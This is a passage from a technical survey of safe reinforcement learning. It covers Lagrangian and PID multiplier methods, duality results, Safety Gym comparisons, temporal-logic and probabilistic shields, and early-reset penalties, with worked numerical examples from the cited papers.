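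A multiplier that changes slowly is a problem for safety during training. In one test of RCPO, a rover had to reach a goal in a grid world with more rocks along the shorter routes. A crash ended the episode, and the limit on the probability of a crash was 1% in one version and 50% in the other. The multiplier started at 0.6, which made a crash as bad as 60 extra steps, and its learning rate was 0.000025. Under the 1% limit, even if the rover crashed in every episode, raising the multiplier by 0.1 would take about 4,000 updates. RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method without a critic, but that comparison does not cover the number of crashes.

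The other tests limited average torque to 25% for six simulated robots. RCPO ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, slightly over the limit for three of them. Its main advantage was that it did not need a penalty set separately for each robot. A fixed penalty coefficient of 0.1 kept the ant within the limit at a good reward, but left the swimmer at 32.8% and reduced the half-cheetah's reward to about zero. RCPO reached a reward of 1,547 on the half-cheetah, at 26.7% torque. On the two-legged walker, RCPO did worse than training with no penalty, finishing at 25.2% torque and a reward of 592, compared with 24.6% and 3,364.

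### The zero duality gap and its limits

Reversing the order of the two searches could in principle change the answer. The optimal value of the dual problem is at least as high as the best return under the constraint, and the difference is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

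This is surprising because the return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap. The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is also achieved by some policy. For example, if a cautious policy earns 100 at a cost of 0 and a fast one earns 200 at a cost of 50, then some policy earns 150 at a cost of 25. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and for each limit there is a λ at which the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

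The result is exact only if the agent can represent every possible policy. For a network that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times ε/(1 − γ). They acknowledge that commonly used networks are less flexible, since most output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

None of this limits the cost of the policies the agent runs before it reaches the optimum. In the algorithm that Paternain and colleagues analyse, λ starts at 0, so the first policy maximises reward alone. The algorithm then trains a nearly optimal policy for each new value of λ before changing λ again. A real robot trained this way would have to learn an unsafe gait thoroughly before the penalty first rose. Methods that update the policy and multiplier in parallel avoid this thorough training, but their initial penalty may still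 be much too low.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the right multiplier may not identify a safe policy. For the two policies above, with a limit of 25, the best choice is the mixture that earns 150. At λ = 2, the fast policy's penalised reward is 200 − 2 × 50 = 100, but the cautious policy and the mixture also get 100, so the agent has no reason to choose the mixture. The fast policy has the highest penalised reward if λ is slightly below 2, and the cautious policy does if λ is slightly above 2. A learner that always picks the best policy for the current λ therefore switches between a cost of 50 and a cost of 0.

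Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multiplier keeps changing while the agent acts, such switching satisfies the constraint in the long-run average with probability 1, and the reward is close to optimal. But if the process is stopped at an arbitrary update, the current policy may not meet the limit. A guarantee on the average may be acceptable for something like energy use, but it is less acceptable for falls, because a later period of excessive caution does not undo damage to the robot.

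They also measured the delay in their experiment, in which an agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. With a standard primal-dual method, the multiplier for one region passed the critical value after about 382,000 rollouts (short runs of 10 steps), but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The method had to relearn the appropriate behaviour each time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving λ to the policy as an input and training it on many values of λ beforehand, so that it can switch at once. This helps a trained agent keep to its limits but does little to reduce failures during training, because the agent still has to practise with low values of λ, at which unsafe behaviour brings more reward than penalty.

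The duality gap can also be positive if the constraint must hold for every environment in a range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which an uncertain transition probability produces a positive gap. The gap is zero if that probability has a single known value.

### Safety Gym: CPO against Lagrangian methods

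By 2019 researchers had both CPO and several Lagrangian methods, but tested them on different tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a common set of simulated environments for agents that must respect safety constraints while they train. Its three robots are Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has three tasks, which are to move to a series of goals, press the correct buttons, and push a box to a target.

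The main benchmark combines the robots and tasks with two densities of obstacles, which makes 18 environments. The robot has to avoid different combinations of hazardous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The layout is randomised at the start of each episode so that the robot can't memorise a route. Each step with one or more unsafe interactions has a cost of 1, and the episode still runs for its full 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode, or 2.5% of steps.

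They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a simpler relative of TRPO that clips the objective to discourage large changes in the policy. The baselines were the original TRPO and PPO, which ignore cost. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO is 1. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, and "training cost rate" is the cost per step over all of training.

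| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Training cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% to 98% of PPO's excess cost, and CPO removed about 41%. This reversed the earlier finding of Achiam and colleagues that CPO kept closer to its limits than a primal-dual method did. Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to approximation errors in CPO, and infer that these environments are harder than those used to test it before. They left out the failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments, and tuned all the algorithms by hand without claiming to have found the best settings.

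Much of the safety came with poor task performance. The Lagrangian methods earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return, and on the Doggo robot PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0 of it and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. A robot that never learns its task can easily keep to a cost limit. The Point robot is a better test because it is easy to steer. There TRPO-Lagrangian was much safer than CPO but much worse at the task. It earned 0.565 of PPO's return with 0.014 of PPO's excess cost, while CPO earned 1.005 of the return with 0.353 of the excess cost.

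The last column covers failures during training, which many comparisons omit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies look only at the final policy's return and cost. The Lagrangian methods cut the training cost rate to about a quarter of PPO's, a large improvement but far smaller than the reduction in the final policy's excess. The two columns measure different things, since the training cost rate also counts costs within the limit. Ray and colleagues point out that model-free on-policy methods can lower the training cost rate only partly, since they cannot reuse old failures.

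### PID Lagrangian methods

Stooke and colleagues noticed that engineers had long dealt with the same kind of oscillation in other systems. The standard update adds up all past differences between cost and limit, and control engineers call such a rule integral control. A thermostat that worked this way would keep raising the heating until the room was already warm enough. The usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. Applied to the multiplier, it becomes

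λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running sum of Δ, reset to zero whenever it would become negative. ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The coefficients K_P, K_I and K_D weight the three terms, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes the extra penalty as the cost comes down. In the numerical example above, with K_P = 0.2, the first update raises the multiplier from 2 to 4.1 instead of 2.1. The cost reaches the limit of 25 after 9 updates, dips to 23.6, and then settles at the limit without exceeding it again. The excess over the limit, summed over updates, is about 38. Without the proportional term, it is 100 before the cost first reaches the limit and another 200 in every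 later cycle.

The integral term is still necessary. If the cost stayed exactly at the limit, the other two terms would be zero, so only the accumulated sum can hold the multiplier at 2. Without it, the cost would settle above the limit. The derivative term can raise the penalty while the cost is still below the limit but climbing quickly. It is zero when the cost is falling, so that it doesn't slow the improvement.

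A multiplier that can jump requires two other changes. RCPO's single critic learns the value of r − λc, so its estimates are outdated whenever λ changes suddenly. Stooke and colleagues therefore train one critic for reward and another for cost. They also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise produce very large updates.

They tested the method on Safety Gym with PPO as the underlying algorithm. When the Doggo robot had to press buttons, proportional control damped the cost oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the robot still earned a good reward. To compare settings, they summed the excess over the limit across all the policies of a training run and averaged four runs per setting. Proportional control lowered this total for K_I below 0.1 in all four environments reported for this comparison, which included all three robots. The derivative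 term removed the initial overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the robot's return. At K_I = 0.1 the multiplier swung between extremes, so the robot alternated between pursuing the task and avoiding cost. A proportional term with a moderate K_I kept the penalty steadier, which let the robot keep learning the task. This is the strongest evidence that some violations under Lagrangian methods come from the update rule and not from an unavoidable conflict between safety and reward.

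PID control would probably help less with rare failures, because their rate is as hard to measure here as it is for CPO. If each episode has a 1% chance of a fall, about 74% of 30-episode batches have no falls, and the rest have a measured failure rate of at least 3.3%. The proportional and derivative terms would respond mainly to this noise. Stooke and colleagues smooth both terms to reduce its effect, but heavier smoothing brings back some of the delay they are meant to remove.

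### Language models and robot models

The same multiplier is also used to train language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the helpfulness and the harmfulness of a model's answers separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments, and balanced the two with a Lagrange multiplier. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%. *SafeVLA* (2025) applied constrained learning to a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, and reported about 84% less cumulative safety cost in simulation than the previous best method, with a slightly higher success rate. These figures are for finished models. A harmful answer during training usually reaches nobody outside the laboratory, so a multiplier that reacts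 late is much less of a problem for a language model than for a robot that learns on its own hardware.

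## Shielding: blocking actions with a model of the environment

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that could lead to a violation, whereas a Lagrange multiplier rises only after a violation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea from earlier work on monitoring software and hardware while they run. A shield does not need examples of failure, so it can protect the agent starting in the first episode, but someone has to supply a model of what the environment might do.

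### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Linear temporal logic, the version used here, adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". For a water tank that holds 100 litres, the rule

G(level < 100)

means that the tank never overflows. Rules can also refer to the order of events. Alshiekh and colleagues require that a valve, once opened, stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear:

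G( (closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open) )

With one step per second, a valve that is closed now and open at the next step must also be open at the two steps after that.

Shields enforce safety rules. If a safety rule is broken, there is a specific moment when the violation becomes certain. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "the robot eventually reaches its charger" is not, because the robot might still arrive no matter how long it has taken.

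### From the rule to a blocked action

The paper's running example is a water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new setting for three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and the agent does not know in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The agent learns to save energy while the shield enforces the rules on the water level and valve.

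The designer first writes an abstraction of the environment, a coarse description with finitely many states that lists what can happen next. It must include everything the real tank can do, but it contains no probabilities and no information about energy.

An algorithm then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game between the environment and the system. At each step, the environment can pick any observation the abstraction allows, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the rule is ever broken. For the tank, the game has 602 states, which record the water level and how long the valve must keep its setting.

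To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the states where the rule still holds. It deletes every state where no action is guaranteed to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can obey the rule forever. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in this region.

Suppose the level is 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second. Two litres may flow in and none out, which would bring the level to 100, so the algorithm deletes this state. It then deletes the state with 96 litres and two more seconds to go, because that state can lead to the one at 98. Opening the valve at 94 litres can lead to the state at 96, so the shield blocks "open" at 94. At 93 litres the level can reach at most 99 before the valve may close, so the shield allows the action. Similarly,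 the shield blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, since up to 3 litres could drain before the valve may open again.

The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds 94 litres because the tank could overflow. The tank is in no danger while the valve stays closed, and even opening it might do no harm if enough water flowed out. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never blocks more than necessary, in the sense that every blocked action would, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, create a chance of breaking the rule whatever the agent does later.

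The guarantee covers every step of training, however badly the agent has learned, but only if the abstraction includes everything the environment can do. If the valve could let in 3 litres per second, more than the abstraction allows, opening it at 93 litres could overflow the tank. The algorithm counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system, so the shield does not guard against it.

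### Offering safe actions or correcting the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The agent is effectively in an environment where the unsafe actions do not exist, so it can learn with an ordinary algorithm. SQRL, discussed below, removes actions in a similar way but relies on a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. It also works with an already trained controller that wasn't designed for use with a shield. When the shield replaces an action during training, the agent uses the resulting reward to update its estimate for the executed action, and the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about the action it proposed.

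When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent can be penalized for proposing it. The agent then learns to avoid the action without experiencing its consequences. Alternatively, the proposed action can be credited with the reward that the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, which is harmless as long as the shield corrects them. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, because even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy never chooses an unsafe action.

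Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the top choices are unsafe, the agent can update its estimates for all of them in a single step.

With either kind of shield, the agent can still converge to the best policy the shield permits, provided the learning algorithm converges in ordinary Markov decision processes. The agent may need to observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open. A post-posed shield must also replace actions by a fixed rule, or the environment would seem to change during training.

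### Safety and learning speed in the first experiments

The paper tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing the shield took about two seconds or less in the four tests with reported times.

In the driving test, a car learned to circle a block without hitting the walls. The shield needed data only on which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both learned the best policy, but the shielded ones learned it much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without rescued divers. The shielded agent followed both rules and scored about as well as an agent without a shield.

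Penalizing corrected actions did not always help. In the larger grid world, where a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the shortest path. Agents that received a penalty or proposed only one action learned a worse route. In the smaller grid world, an agent with three ranked actions and a penalty reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations did not.

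These results show that a shield can speed up learning as well as prevent failures, probably because the agent wastes less time on episodes that end in a crash. But the tasks were small, and in the grid worlds the abstraction described the environment exactly. The paper plots rewards but does not report how many failures the unshielded agents had.

### When no action is completely safe

If a robot can slip at any step, there may be no action that rules out a fall, and the winning region is then empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare the probabilities of breaking the rule. Their model is a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities. For each action, a program called a model checker computes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield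 allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If δ = 0.5 and the safest action has a 2% risk, the shield allows actions with risks of up to 4%. But if the safest action has a 40% risk, it allows risks of up to 80%, so δ does not limit the overall probability of failure.

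The shield calculates the risk of an action by assuming that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. A learning agent won't always do so, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still break the rule with high probability. They mention a stricter shield that assumes the worst later choices, but it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

They tested the method on Pac-Man, after learning the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. The shield used a lookahead of ten steps. Each run had 300 training episodes, and an episode ended only when Pac-Man had collected every dot or a ghost had caught him. The share of training episodes that ended in capture is therefore 100% minus the published win rate.

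| Maze | Ghosts | Captured, no shield | Captured, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 96% | 16% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 96% | 60% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 99% | 93% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 100% | 100% | −129 | 340 |

With one ghost, the shield reduced captures from about 288 to 48. With three or four ghosts, it hardly reduced them, because the ghosts can surround Pac-Man over more than ten steps. The scores still improved, since he survived longer and collected more dots. In a second test, a forklift had to avoid other vehicles in a warehouse. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%.

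Building such a shield takes a lot of computation. A full model of one of the Pac-Man mazes has about 10^50 states, mainly because of the possible combinations of remaining dots. The dots don't affect safety, and leaving them out reduces the number to about 10^12. Jansen and colleagues then calculated each decision separately and treated the ghosts as independent. The largest maze still took about 269,000 runs of the model checker and five and a half hours on one processor core.

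### Learning the model with statistical guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to all these shields, which is that somebody must supply the model. For a robot on unfamiliar terrain, such a model may be as hard to obtain as a safe controller.

A shield built on transition probabilities estimated from data inherits the errors in those estimates. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead learn a range for each probability, wide enough that all the ranges contain their true values at once with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This gives a robust Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities can take any values within the ranges, and the shield has to work for the worst of these values.

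The ranges are wide when data are scarce. Suppose there are 10,000 unknown probabilities, the overall confidence is 95%, and an action has never led to a fall. After 10 trials of that action, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 72% on the probability of a fall. The limit drops to 1.3% after 1,000 trials and to about 0.06% after 20,000.

The shield keeps a violation budget, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still use up. The budget starts at the overall limit p. At each step, the agent's probabilities ρ(a) of choosing each action must satisfy

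Σₐ ρ(a) · max E[ v(s′) ] ≤ y

Here y is the current budget and v(s′) is the budget the agent will have in the next state s′, which may depend on the action. The maximum is over all transition probabilities within the ranges. The budget in a state cannot be lower than the smallest failure probability the agent can guarantee from there, and after a failure it counts as 1.

For example, suppose the limit is 5% and an action has a worst-case failure probability of 2% but is otherwise harmless. Taking it once leaves a budget of about 3.1%, because 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.031 ≈ 0.05. Taking it again leaves about 1.1%. The agent then cannot choose the action with certainty a third time, but it may choose it with a probability of about one half and a safe action otherwise. A shield that checked each step separately against a 5% limit would allow the action every time, and after 100 repetitions the worst-case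 probability of a failure would be 87%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits keeps the failure probability at or below p for all transition probabilities in the ranges. They also prove that it is approximately optimal, meaning that for any policy that is safe in this worst-case sense, the shield permits one with almost the same return. The difference disappears if the risk calculation is exact. This second theorem has further conditions, including a limit on how much information the safety model may leave out. Since the true environment lies within the ranges with 95% confidence, the safety guarantee holds for it with the same confidence. But the shield may block a policy that is safe in reality if there is not yet enough data to confirm its safety.

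### Whether gathering the data is safe

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected the data for these ranges in a simulator. They sampled every action in every state of the safety model between 10 and 20,000 times, including the dangerous actions that the finished shield is supposed to block. At 20,000 samples each, a grid world with 225 states and five actions would need 22.5 million samples. On a real robot, this sampling would cause the failures that the shield should prevent. If the data come from a simulator, the guarantee applies to the robot only if the simulator and the robot behave alike. The method also requires as input either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

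The experiments covered six small environments, including grid worlds with bombs and a Pac-Man game with one ghost. The robust shields met the required safety level in all of them, but shields built on simple estimates often missed it when samples were few. With more data, agents using robust shields earned rewards close to those of agents using a shield with a perfect model. The algorithm sometimes could not construct a robust shield when it had too little data. The safety measurements are rough because each used 15 episodes and three random seeds.

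The largest safety model had 4,950 states. Dividing each of a four-legged robot's 12 joint angles into ten intervals would give 10^12 states, before including any speeds. The method is therefore still far from usable on the robots in the CPO and Safety Gym experiments, unless someone finds a much smaller description of what makes them fall.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) object that methods that collect the data first ignore safety while doing so. They give their agent the possible transitions but not the probabilities, which it estimates while learning the task. By default, it recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

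At first almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield allows those that look nearly as safe as the best one. If it blocked unfamiliar actions, the agent would never learn that some are harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick a random action at 5% of steps and exempt these actions from the shield, which leaves about five unprotected actions in an episode of 100 steps.

In most of the five environments, which had 202 to 2,000 states, there were still about as many failures during training as with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The final policies did not always meet the intended 5% limit on the probability of failure. In an aircraft task, where the agent had to keep its distance from another plane, the default version ended with a probability of 8.3%. The other plane moved at random, so the agent needed more data, and the shield mostly used its fallback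 rule.

How far the shield looked ahead could matter even more. In one task, the agent chose between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but with a delayed risk. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the risky road, which led to failure 40.1% of the time. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead prevented this entirely.

### Rules that change while the robot is moving

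A shield for a fixed rule is of little use to a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, because each new obstacle changes the rule. Recomputing the shield each time may take too long, and preparing one for every combination of 20 possible obstacles would require more than a million shields. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute one shield per obstacle in advance, then combine the shields for the obstacles that the robot's sensors detect.

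The combined shield first keeps only the actions that all the separate shields allow. This can leave a state with no permitted action, for example when a fast robot can avoid one obstacle only by swerving left and another only by swerving right. The algorithm deletes any such state and every action that might lead to it, and repeats the process as in the water-tank game.

A new obstacle could also appear when it is too late to avoid it. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything outside the sensors' range as unsafe, so that the robot can always stay within that range. The robot keeps its current shield until a new one covers its present state. The researchers prove that switching shields this way is safe for stationary obstacles if the model of the robot's movement and of possible disturbances is correct.

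In simulated navigation, the robot had no safety violations. The advance computation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than recomputing the shield. A few seconds per step is still slow for a fast-moving robot. Corsi and colleagues tested the shields on controllers that were already trained. They note that the same shields would also work during training, but they did not measure failures there.

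## Early resets as a penalty, and Leave No Trace

Shields prevent failures but need a model of the environment, whereas an early reset needs only the failure signal. When a failure occurs, the episode ends and the environment restarts. Simulated walking tasks usually do this whenever the robot falls. The reset doesn't prevent the failure that triggered it, but it affects what the agent learns, because the agent loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

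### What a failure costs the agent

A step that ends the episode has no next state, so the Bellman equation loses its next-state value term and the critic learns to predict only that step's reward. Everything after a failure therefore counts as zero, and the agent has a reason to avoid failure only if continuing is worth more than zero.

If a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and stays upright, its future reward with a discount factor of 0.99 is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The robot loses this reward if it falls, so the early reset acts as a penalty of about 100 even though the reward function contains no explicit penalty.

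Now suppose the reward is −1 per step, which designers use to make a robot reach a goal quickly. Until the robot learns to reach the goal, continuing is worth about −100 and falling is worth 0, so it learns to fall as soon as possible. To prevent this, the designer has to add an explicit penalty of more than 100 for a fall. Once the robot can reach the goal in 20 steps, continuing is worth about −18, and a penalty of 20 is enough.

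In a task that never ends, adding 2 to every reward would not change which policy is best. With early resets it can, because a robot that falls loses the extra 2 on every remaining step. Many walking tasks include such a constant, called an alive bonus. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed it from three simulated robots because it implicitly builds the safety objective into the task reward. If the bonus stays in, even a baseline with no safety method is penalized for falling. Early resets also affect the training curves in the SQRL experiments, discussed below.

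### Why a fixed penalty is hard to size

When outcomes are random, a penalty discourages failure but does not cap its probability. With a penalty of 100, an action that raises the probability of a fall by one percentage point reduces expected reward by 1, so the agent takes it whenever it earns more than 1 in extra reward. The resulting failure rate depends on how much reward risky actions bring, which the designer rarely knows in advance. Lagrangian methods instead adjust the penalty during training.

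The right penalty size also depends on how long before the failure the agent makes its mistake. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but leads to one whatever the agent does, such as when a car is moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The agent can keep earning reward in such a state, while discounting shrinks the penalty for the later failure.

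They derive a sufficient penalty for deterministic environments, assuming that failure follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. After a failure, the agent receives −C at every step forever, which is worth −C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. An unsafe action then earns at most the highest reward r_max for H steps, followed by −C forever. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward r_min forever. The safe action is always better if

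C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The table converts this into a single penalty at the moment of failure, C/(1 − γ), for γ = 0.99.

| Reward per step | Steps from mistake to failure | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| always 1 | any | none |
| always −1 | any | above 100 |
| 0 to 1 | 10 | above 11 |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | above 173 |
| −1 to 1 | 10 | above 121 |

A designer who does not know H could choose a very large penalty C, but this slows learning. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures, but reward grew more slowly.

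Whatever its size, a penalty teaches an agent without a model only after the first failures have happened.

### Ending the episode in place of a constraint

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses early resets as a general way to handle constraints. It ends a CMDP episode as soon as the total cost exceeds the limit and gives the agent a low termination reward. Any ordinary RL algorithm can then solve the problem, provided the state includes the cost so far.

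They prove that if the termination reward is low enough, the best policy in this problem is also the best policy in the CMDP. A policy that meets the limit never triggers termination, so its return is the same in both problems. If a policy breaks the limit, it gets only the rewards it earned before then, plus the termination reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a termination reward below −1,000 makes every policy that breaks the limit worse than every policy that meets it.

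The proof assumes a deterministic environment. If the robot can slip at random, the two problems may have different solutions. A CMDP with a 5% limit on the failure probability allows any policy at or below 5%, whereas an extremely low termination reward makes the agent minimise the failure probability almost regardless of how much task reward it loses. Sun and colleagues used termination rewards of only −10 in mazes and −1 elsewhere in their experiments, since lower values made the agent more cautious and reduced its task reward.

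Resetting after every violation also keeps the agent from seeing much beyond the area around its starting point. Sun and colleagues therefore gave TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm, a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps. In a maze with lava, their agent succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials on an easy layout and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. Plain TD3 succeeded in 2 out of 10 on each layout, CPO in 4 easy trials and no hard ones, and a Lagrangian version of PPO in 3 easy trials and 1 hard one.

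In the tasks with a cost budget, such as 25 units per episode, they ended the episode at the first unit of cost. On a car navigation task, this stricter rule led to lower cost and higher reward than tracking the remaining budget. But the rule can make a task impossible. If a ring of costly ground surrounds the agent and the budget allows one crossing, an agent that restarts at the first cost never learns what to do outside the ring.

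The episode ends only after a violation, so Sun and colleagues claim too much when they say that their method solves the problem of constraint violations during training. The stricter rule limits each episode to one violation, but shorter episodes mean more episodes in the same number of training steps. A robot that falls every 100 steps falls 10,000 times in a million steps of training.

### Foreseeing the failure with a learned model

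An agent with a model of its environment can learn from predicted failures. SMBPO, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, trains several networks on real experience to predict the next state. It then uses them to generate 10-step sequences from states the agent has visited, and trains the agent on these sequences. The designer supplies a function that identifies unsafe states, so predicted failures receive the same penalty as real ones. SMBPO calculates C from the formula above, using the lowest and highest rewards observed so far.

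If the environment is deterministic and C is large enough, the best policy in the penalised problem never takes an unsafe action when a safe one exists. The penalty doesn't change the rewards of policies that never fail, so if the agent starts in a safe state, the solution is the same as that of a CMDP that allows no failures.

For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result. It assumes that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst of them. The agent's preferred action is then safe in any state where some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The theorem does not cover the algorithm they tested, which averages over the networks because planning for the worst case made exploration too cautious.

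Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random environments, but it does not work as written. They define an action as unsafe if the later probability of failure is at least p whatever the agent does, and assume that failure then follows within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for C is valid only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but they note that q cannot exceed p, so the condition cannot be met. The underlying problem is that an action just below the threshold p leads to failure almost as often as one just above it, so a larger penalty lowers the value of both.

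In tests on four simulated robots with five seeds each, SMBPO reached similar or better rewards than model-free safety methods, with a fraction of the total failures during training. The baselines included a Lagrangian method, RCPO, SQRL and Recovery RL. However, SMBPO could use the designer's function to check whether imagined states were unsafe, while the baselines had to learn about danger from experience. SMBPO runs also took up to 72 hours each on one graphics processor.

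### Intervening first, then ending the episode

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method that ends the learner's episode before a failure. SAILR requires a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, such as one that brakes. When the learner proposes an action that is too risky, the backup policy takes over the robot. The learner's own data end there, with a reward of −1, as if the proposed action had ended the episode.

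SAILR measures risk relative to the backup policy. It estimates the discounted probability of failure if the robot takes the proposed action and the backup policy acts afterwards. It then subtracts the probability of failure if the backup policy acts from the start, and intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold η. This lets the learner try other actions in a state where the backup policy would probably fail too, whereas a rule based on absolute risk would block every action there.

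The failure probability during training is at most the backup policy's estimated failure probability plus (σ + η)/(1 − γ), where σ measures the error in the risk estimates. This bound holds for any learner from the first episode on. With γ = 0.99 and perfect estimates, η = 0.0001 adds one percentage point to the bound, but η = 0.01 adds 100, which makes it useless.

The best policy in the modified problem never triggers an intervention, so it loses no return if the best constrained policy would never trigger one either. If the best constrained policy would trigger one with a discounted probability of 1%, the theorem bounds the loss at 2 units of return out of a possible 100. The result requires the intervention rule to permit at least one action in every state. Otherwise, the agent may trigger an intervention despite the −1 penalty because it earned more than that beforehand.

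Wagener and colleagues also bound the failure probability after training, when the backup policy is no longer there. The bound grows by the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return in the modified problem. A gap of one unit out of 100 is enough to make the bound useless, so it gives little assurance about an imperfectly trained network.

The SAILR experiments used a point robot, with ten seeds, and a simulated half-cheetah, with eight. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than CPO and two Lagrangian baselines. One version, which intervened according to the predicted height of part of the body, had no failures in training but was consistently unsafe afterwards, probably because it left some states without a permitted action. As with shields, the low failure counts depend on prior knowledge. SAILR started with a backup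 policy and a description of the unsafe region, and several versions also used a model of the robot's dynamics.

### Ending the reward with a probability

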